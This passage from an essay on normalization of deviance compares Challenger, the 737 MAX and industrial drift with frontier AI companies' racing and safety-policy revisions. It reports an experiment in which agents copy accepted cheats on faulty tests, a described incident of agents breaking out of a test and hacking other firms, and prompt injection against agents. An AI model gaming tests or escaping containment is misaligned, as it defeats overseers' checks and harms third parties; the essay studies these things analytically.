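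Staff did break some rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not. In December 1985 the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell proposed closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy called an error. By then the habit of accepting erosion was well established, but these lapses removed one of the last prompts to discuss the erosion.

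The commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan emphasized culture when she should have emphasized power. Some evidence supports the harsher reading. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president, Robert Lund, in writing that a failed joint would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". Lund agreed that a leak would be catastrophic and set up a task force, but the flights continued.

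Lund and Mulloy therefore knew how bad a failure would be. They knowingly accepted the erosion, but whether they also knowingly accepted a serious risk to the crew depends on how likely they thought a failure was. They were confident partly because of laboratory tests and partly because no shuttle had been lost.

### What 24 safe flights could show

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

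Challenger's last launch was the program's twenty-fifth. To see how much the first 24 flights could prove, suppose that every flight had the same probability *p* of ending in a loss, and that each outcome was independent of the others. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the record does not rule out at the usual 95% standard:

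*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117, or about 12%.

The safe flights alone could not rule out a loss rate of roughly one in nine, though the actual rate was probably lower. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in 100,000 by this method, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The table gives the chance of 24 safe flights at four different loss rates.

| Chance of losing the shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
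|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 1 in 25 (record of earlier rockets) | 38% |
| About 1 in 9 (the 95% limit) | 5% |

The third row uses Feynman's failure rate for mature solid-fuel rockets, about one in 50 flights, and doubles it because the shuttle had two of them. Under the engineers' estimate, 24 safe flights in a row were still the most likely result, so the record did little to show whether the engineers or the managers were right. Someone who first considered the two estimates equally likely should have ended at about 56 to 44 in favor of the managers.

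Assuming that the flights were identical and independent makes the record look more informative than it was. NASA changed the putty, the leak check and the weight of the booster cases between flights, and Challenger's joint was 22 degrees colder than any before it. At least one flight also returned safely with an eroded ring. Some officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the ring had eroded only a third as deeply as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but its designers never meant it to crack, so the crack is a sign that they have misunderstood something.

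He found that standards had slipped in the same way for the shuttle's main engines, which a different group looked after. NASA's original rule allowed an engine part to run for half as long as two samples had survived in tests, and aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest crack. Officials later argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. This second case supports Vaughan's view that the cause lay in how NASA worked, not just in a few managers at Marshall.

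### The evidence from other industries

Vaughan based her theory on one organization and one disaster. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, looked for the process elsewhere. From 147 papers found in a February 2021 search, they kept 33 on dangerous industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, aviation and rail. They grouped the relevant passages into seven themes. Four concern the organization: production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, and culture. The others are growing used to risk, the absence of bad consequences, and how well an organization responds to early warnings.

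All seven themes appeared in each of the main industry groups, though not equally. Eight of nine papers on energy and other process industries discussed people growing used to risk, but only three of fourteen on healthcare did. In one example of unsafe practice becoming normal, some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anesthesia has fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. In another, train drivers on some routes pass so many caution signals that the signals come to mean little to them. Several papers also describe people dropping older precautions after a new safety device is introduced, because they expect the device to catch any mistake.

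The review is better evidence that researchers in many industries find the idea useful than that the process is common. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the papers offered no new data and that only one person coded them. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and nobody had tested the model they drew from the papers. They also searched for phrases such as "normalization of deviance", so they were unlikely to find a hospital where staff cut a corner for ten years without harm, or noticed the drift and reversed it. We therefore cannot tell from the review how often a tolerated shortcut ends in disaster, or whether companies that have disasters tolerate more shortcuts than other companies.

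### Applying the idea to AI companies

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions for such a drift already exist at frontier AI companies. They take four mechanisms from the research on disasters and look for each one in the industry:

- Production pressure comes from rivalry between companies and between the United States and China. People who urge caution have to win the argument against people who urge speed.
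- False assurance from past success arises when a company treats good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence that the next model will be safe.
- Structural secrecy follows from dividing safety researchers, product staff and executives into groups with different information and incentives.
- Erosion of independent oversight happens when a regulator comes to rely on the company it regulates. The comparison is with Boeing's 737 MAX, where Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally supervised. AI companies write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks.

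The evidence for the four is uneven. The companies clearly police themselves, although "erosion" is an odd word to use when there was hardly any oversight to begin with. Structural secrecy is harder to show. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained that products came first. But if *Fortune*'s sources are right, the executives who refused OpenAI's superalignment team more computing power knew the team was running short, so in that case the information did reach them.

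They acknowledge that their evidence does not prove normalization, since it is also consistent with companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions. The full record of a drift becomes available only after a failure, when investigators can demand the documents. An O-ring can be measured, but it is often unclear whether odd behavior in an AI model is a warning or just how the model works. AI companies also know more about these dangers than NASA did. That knowledge may not be enough, since NASA still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to foam damage that it had come to treat as routine. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies in response to new safety findings or to moves by competitors.

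The closest thing to the O-ring record would be a company's complete list of worrying test results, each with the reason for releasing the model anyway. If the company were normalizing these results, its reviewers would treat a result as surprising in one review and expected in a later one, and would set a new limit just above the worst case so far. A company that was learning would instead explain the surprising result, or change the model until the result stopped occurring. If such lists exist, companies could share them with an outside reviewer without waiting for a disaster.

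In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI models act on their own output. A model may misread an instruction, or obey one that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email, which is known as prompt injection. Rehberger argues that software should therefore check whatever a model produces before acting on it. Companies that skip the check usually suffer no harm, so they keep skipping it and eventually take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. The programmer Simon Willison, recommending the essay in a post of the same title, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused a financial loss big enough to make headlines.

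A clean record is even weaker evidence here than it was for the shuttle. Attackers look for weaknesses and reuse whatever works, so past attempts are a poor guide to the next one. Many companies also build on the same few models, so one successful attack could work against all of them, and a thousand customers without an incident do not count as a thousand independent trials.

Some of Rehberger's examples, though, show companies knowingly accepting a danger rather than coming to see it as normal. He notes that companies sell AI agents while warning customers that the agent might compromise their computers. These companies foresaw the danger and decided to sell the product anyway. Normalization describes the customers better, if they read the warning the first time, saw nothing go wrong, and gave the agent access to more of their files.

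### An experiment with AI agents

The Challenger record cannot show what would have happened if a review in 1984 had rejected the eroded rings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used experiments to study that kind of question in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

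Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled each submission "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

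Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The official label strongly affected copying even when the code was identical. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat labeled as accepted, but only 68% did so when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

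Vaid also tested warnings by having an honest agent tell its team that the test was faulty and repeat the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted". Boisjoly faced a similar obstacle, since his memo reached people who already had several signed reviews on file that described erosion as acceptable.

The experiments isolate one part of normalization, in which official acceptance of a violation makes the next one more likely, but they leave out much of the rest. NASA's engineers moved their limit gradually over four years, whereas a single accepted cheat immediately raised the most-tested model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The agents were also breaking an explicit rule, while the engineers Vaughan studied were mostly following theirs. And the record gave the agents working code as well as permission,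 which probably explains why many copied cheats labeled as rejected.

The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, only slightly higher than for agents that had seen no cheat. At NASA, by contrast, people who had not made the original decision inherited the acceptance through the files. One of them was Mulloy, who took over the boosters in November 1982, a year after the first erosion.

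The experiments involved no people, so they cannot establish how engineers or managers behave. Models learn from human writing and may pick up human habits of conformity, but they have no careers to protect and will not meet the people put at risk. Responses also varied by model. OpenAI's models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The results apply more directly to companies that use teams of agents to write software, where one accepted shortcut could spread within hours.

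A similar experiment on people would be easy to design. Sedlar and colleagues suggest giving workers fictional scenarios that differ in a single detail. Researchers could show experienced engineers the same report of a damaged part, but tell half of them that an earlier review had accepted the damage and the other half that it was still under investigation. They could then ask the engineers whether they would approve the next launch.

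## How pressure and competition set the direction

Normalization explains how people come to accept a departure from a safety standard, but not why successive departures tend to go in the same direction. If managers at the invented AI company had changed its test schedule for unrelated reasons, we would expect some of the tests to have grown longer. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who spent decades studying industrial risk, offered the explanation that people feel the pressure of cost and workload every day but get little warning of danger until something goes wrong.

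### Work that moves toward an unseen limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as bounded by three limits: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe operation. Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so people try small variations. They keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Both pressures push work away from the limits on cost and workload and toward the limit on safety. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while someone keeps it up.

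People rarely know how close they are to the safety limit. Dangerous industries rely on several layers of protection, so a crew that skips one check usually sees nothing happen. The crew's real margin also depends on what other departments have done. Suppose a ferry can lose 10 units of stability before it becomes dangerous. The cargo office uses up 4 by accepting heavier trucks, the ticket office 4 by selling extra places, and the schedulers 4 by leaving too little time in port to pump out ballast water. Each office compares its own change with the ship's original design and finds 6 units to spare, although together they have used 12.

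Rasmussen's real-world example was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to choices about the ship's design, the harbor, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines. The people making them were all trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how all the choices fit together. Rasmussen doubted that removing any single cause would have helped much, because another would probably have set off an accident later.

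Rasmussen saw the same migration at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and blamed pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this explanation badly because a Soviet power station had no competitors, though a state production plan can put just as much pressure on staff. He also started from accidents, so his cases cannot show how many firms drift for a while and stop before an accident happens. He writes that management "will normally supply an effective 'cost gradient'", so managers choose how much pressure to apply even when they don't choose where it leads.

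In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify, as Barkett and colleagues summarize it. One of Dekker's cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000 after a large screw that controlled part of the tail wore out. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw every few hundred flight hours. The airline lengthened the interval several times, to about 2,550 hours, and the regulator accepted the changes.

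Rasmussen warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." An AI company's tests are its measuring channel. Cutting them saves time, but it is an unusually risky shortcut because it leaves the company knowing less about where the safety limit is. Rasmussen preferred making the limit visible to the people working near it over requiring a bigger safety margin, because people tend to use up the extra margin, as some drivers do when their cars get better brakes.

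### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's most popular airliner, which Airbus announced in December 2010. Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. Barkett and colleagues recount that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and that it allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the plane as a variant of the existing one. Airlines could then avoid costly simulator training for their 737 pilots. Boeing was confident enough of this to promise Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training.

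The larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. Boeing's engineers compensated with software called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The early version worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers, required two kinds of sensor reading before it acted, and could move the surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it. The new version could repeatedly move the surface by 2.5 degrees at a time, and it needed only one sensor, which measured the angle of the nose to the oncoming air. Boeing judged each change acceptable. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and the pilots could not overcome the software.

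Meanwhile Boeing took over more of the FAA's certification work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the program's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Congress had authorized delegation, and the FAA had good reasons for it, including a shortage of specialists. But each transfer left fewer people outside Boeing who might have noticed how much MCAS had changed. FAA managers also overruled some of their own engineers' objections.

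| Step | How it came about |
|---|---|
| Modifying the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft | Boeing's leaders decided it |
| Avoiding simulator training | Boeing made it a goal and put it in a sales contract |
| Making MCAS stronger and dependent on one sensor | Engineers approved separate changes |
| Moving certification work to Boeing | The FAA had a policy of delegating, and the share grew with each transfer |
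| Leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Boeing asked for it and the FAA agreed |
| Letting the planes fly after the first crash | The FAA decided it, with Boeing's support |

Only the growth of MCAS, and to some extent the growth of delegation, looks like an emergent strategy. Even these happened within limits that Boeing's leaders had set, since their promise about training discouraged any change that would make the plane seem new. The last decision, the FAA's choice to let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, is the hardest to call unintended. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash came three months later.

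Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety and did not have to prove that anyone wanted a crash. Competition from Airbus explains why modifying the old design was so attractive, but Boeing's leaders knew they had another option.

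### Selection and imitation

Pressure inside a firm usually comes from outside it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian described how outside pressure can produce a pattern that no one intended. He argued that economists could often predict which firms would survive without knowing what managers were trying to do. He was answering critics who said that real managers did not calculate how to maximize profit, as economists assumed. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the travelers will soon be found. In the same way, firms that happen to make a profit survive and others close, so the survivors can look as if they had maximized profit. Alchian required only that they make some profit, and allowed that many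 would owe it to luck.

In an invented example, twenty AI start-ups each choose a testing period of between two and twenty weeks and never change it. Investors stop funding any company that releases its models much later than the leader. After three years, the five surviving companies all test for less than a month. The industry's average testing time has fallen sharply, even though no company shortened its own.

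If selection works as Alchian argued, investigators should find that the mix of companies changes while each company stays much the same. The reports about OpenAI don't fit this pattern, because they describe one company cutting its own tests. Selection also needs many companies and frequent failures, but the AI frontier has only a handful of very rich companies. Selection probably better explains how those few got there, since a laboratory that refused to raise billions of dollars could not have kept up, whatever its founders believed.

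Companies also copy each other. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow alike even when the resemblance doesn't make them more efficient. They described three routes:

- *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and from other organizations that a company depends on. The companies that agreed to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit did so under pressure of this kind, though nobody could force them.
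- *Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers can't tell what works, they copy whoever seems to be succeeding.
- *Normative* pressure comes from professions, whose members share training and ideas of good practice and carry them from one employer to the next.

Competitive pressure can spread caution as well as haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes using it deliberately. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". It depends on researchers being scarce and caring about safety, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way. Being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, but he concedes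 that it also speeds up the whole field.

### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. The model has these parts:

- Each team has a *capability*, *c*, drawn at random from a range between 0 and some maximum, *μ*.
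- Each team chooses a *safety level*, *s*, between 0 and 1. If it wins, *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.
- The remaining variables are the *number of teams*, *n*, and their *information*, meaning whether they know everyone's capability, only their own, or none.

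In one example, two teams have full information. Team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If both take every precaution, A wins by 0.3 and there is no disaster. But if B lowers its safety level to just under 0.7, it overtakes A and has nearly a 70% chance of the full prize, which is worth more to B than the 0.5 it gets from losing safely. A can foresee this, so it lowers its own safety level to 0.6. B would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and winning at that level of risk is worth no more to B than letting A win.

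| | Value to A | Value to B | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take every precaution | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| A takes every precaution, B cuts to just under 0.7 | about 0.35 | about 0.7 | about 30% |
| A cuts to 0.6 and wins | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% |

The teams end up in the bottom row, though both would prefer the top one. B can't credibly promise to stay in the top row, because it would gain by breaking the promise. In general, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rose to 1, A would cut its safety level to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would be 70%. If enmity were 0.3 or lower, B would have nothing to gain by overtaking, and A could take every precaution.

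When no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*ne*), again up to 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. In this version, a disaster is therefore more likely when there are more teams or when *μ* is small, which means that skipping precautions counts for more than skill. But if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, a larger field can be slightly safer, because the winner tends to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

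These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race for one prize, that every precaution slows a team down, and that the teams can't negotiate or inspect each other. The race model also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much danger each level of safety brings. Real AI companies release several AI models a year, share the market, and sometimes win customers by being more reliable. None of them knows the probability of a disaster. The race model is most useful for explaining how people can produce a result they all dislike, and less useful for predicting how large the danger is.

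It also gives "no one chose it" a different meaning from Rasmussen's, because neither team chose the combination of their choices. Rasmussen's workers approach a limit they can't see, while the racing teams see the danger perfectly and accept it. In terms of the four grades of intent, this is foresight, with no drift.

### Structure without a culprit

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe observed that people usually divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and that both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in the chain of causes. A structural analysis examines the earlier incentives that made the last step likely, and how AI itself changes those incentives. In the hospital attack that followed the invented company's fifth release, the criminals misused the model and the fifth manager cut the final week of testing. A structural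 investigator would ask why all five managers had to fit their tests to fixed launch dates, and whether rivals' releases had determined those dates.

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which keep going in the same direction even if someone stops or replaces any one participant, because others take over its role. In Critch's main story, companies hand more and more of their management to AI. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and outgrow those that still wait for human decisions, until their production no longer serves people. Each system does roughly what its owners asked. Making one of them safer would not help, because a less careful competitor would take its customers.

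One way to test this idea is to see whether the direction changes when different people are in charge. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly out of concern for safety. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race by September 2026. Although the founders changed much about how their company worked, they ended up training frontier models at least as fast as OpenAI. Critch's account would predict this, and so would the simpler explanation that people with similar ambitions made a similar decision twice. A structural explanation is most convincing when people with different aims try to go another way and fail, but Anthropic's founders chose to compete at the frontier.

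### Who wanted the pace of 2026?

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were describing their situation in the terms of these models. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (Philstar, 2026). On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies, staff at several frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, which would make it possible to slow down later, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, identified the obstacle as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally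 slow".

More than 1,200 people had signed the letter by the next day. A count quoted by Mowshowitz, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the Google group that includes DeepMind. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI's Geoff Penington was evidently still looking for big improvements in training when he signed. Explaining why he signed, he wrote that he used to wish such improvements were easier to find and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

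In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and safety work could not keep up. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, replied "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking one step on its own, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but said that limits on speed needed coordination among companies, some of it with government support.

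These statements rule out one explanation for the pace. The people in charge cannot say that nobody added up the steps, because they did so in public and signed their names. If a disaster follows, the letter and the essays will be evidence that they foresaw the danger. What the statements leave open is how each leader ranked the alternatives. An executive who calls for a slower industry might

- be willing to slow down alone;
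- be willing to slow down if rivals do the same;
- hope that rivals will slow down while the executive's own company carries on; or
- want no slowdown, but expect to gain from appearing to want one.

Critics suspected Amodei of self-interest. Karpf pointed out that Amodei's company was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public when he asked everyone to slow down. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that some investors called the talk of slowing down an attempt to win rules that would protect the leaders. A leader does have an interest in freezing everyone's position. But in the race model the leader also gains the most from shared precautions, so Amodei would have had reason to make the same proposal whether he was worried, calculating or both. This kind of self-interest explains Altman's agreement less well, since a freeze would have left OpenAI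 behind.

The claim that no company could slow down alone needs qualifying. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the companies could in theory have slowed "at any time", though competition, planned share sales and a White House worried about China all discouraged it. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Others thought the legal risk was real. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that fear of antitrust action could deter useful cooperation. Within a week of the September statements, customers sued several of the companies over an alleged agreement to slow down.

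Some companies did act alone. OpenAI paused its model training after the hacking incident, Altman said in remarks reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On November 30 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. It had also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 were to follow, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

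ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but there is little sign that investors thought six weeks would be ruinous. The delay was also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the earlier pace (2 × 46/52).

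So at least two companies could show some restraint, and competition does not fully explain why they hadn't shown more earlier. Amodei argues that stopping is undesirable as well as infeasible, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He wanted to keep racing, but somewhat more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's racing leads others to race as well, which would mean that the company helped create the pressure it asked Congress to relieve.

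Most of these leaders probably preferred a slower race to the one they were running, but would rather run it than fall behind. If so, each of them chose to go fast, though none chose how fast the whole industry would go. It is harder to know what they would do if rivals really slowed down, but Anthropic's six-week delay offers a test. If OpenAI and Google postpone their own training runs, or let outsiders confirm that they have slowed, their leaders were probably waiting for one another. If they use the six weeks to catch up, their leaders wanted the others to slow down more than they wanted to slow down themselves.

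## How safety policies change one revision at a time

Outsiders rarely see how a company weighs caution against speed, but they can compare successive versions of its safety framework, which are dated and usually list the changes. If the invented company had published its test schedule before every release, anyone could have added up the cuts to testing. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind come close to such a record, although the companies write the explanations of the changes themselves.

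### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. That promise remained through three revisions, and in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

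Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely. It did not cite a rival's release as the trigger, though OpenAI had adopted its own clause about less careful competitors ten months earlier.

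Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply, but wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

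The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. If the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that rivals already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no shares in the company, must both approve the decision. Outsiders therefore get more information, but the policy no longer includes a condition under which Anthropic had promised to stop.

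Anthropic has changed one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In March 2025 it set the threshold at a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year. In April the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July, version 3.4 added that a constant overall rate of progress would not count either, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

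Each change made the threshold harder to cross, or settled an ambiguity in that direction. NASA's managers similarly decided that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure unless it broke. But Anthropic reasonably replies that the threshold was always meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not crossed the old threshold, and version 3.0 has a separate threshold for sabotage that a less capable model could reach. The charge of normalization would be much stronger if, just before each change, Anthropic had estimated internally that a model was close to the threshold.

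### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. According to Fortune's (2025) summary, the original rule was that OpenAI would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule in April 2025 and has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

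This loosened the rule less than it might seem, because the 2023 version scored models after taking their safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already pass. But "sufficiently minimize" leaves more to the judgment of whoever reviews the launch than "medium" did, because "medium" had a written definition for each kind of danger.

OpenAI explained that models were improving faster, so it needed automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. It also said that more companies were building frontier models. Competition had intensified. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model in January, and Google released one in March. But OpenAI also copied good practices from its competitors. It took the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards from Anthropic, and based its criteria for choosing which dangers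 to track partly on Meta's framework.

The 2025 version also dropped persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that its usage rules already restricted political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the first version had described a model so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. He also argued that the need for wider solutions "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

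Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. It published its first framework in May 2024 and added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the same revision, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions of critical capability to the threats that need the strictest governance, and explained in more detail how it assesses risk. It said that it was matching its response to the severity of each danger and that it applied safeguards before models reached these levels. In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

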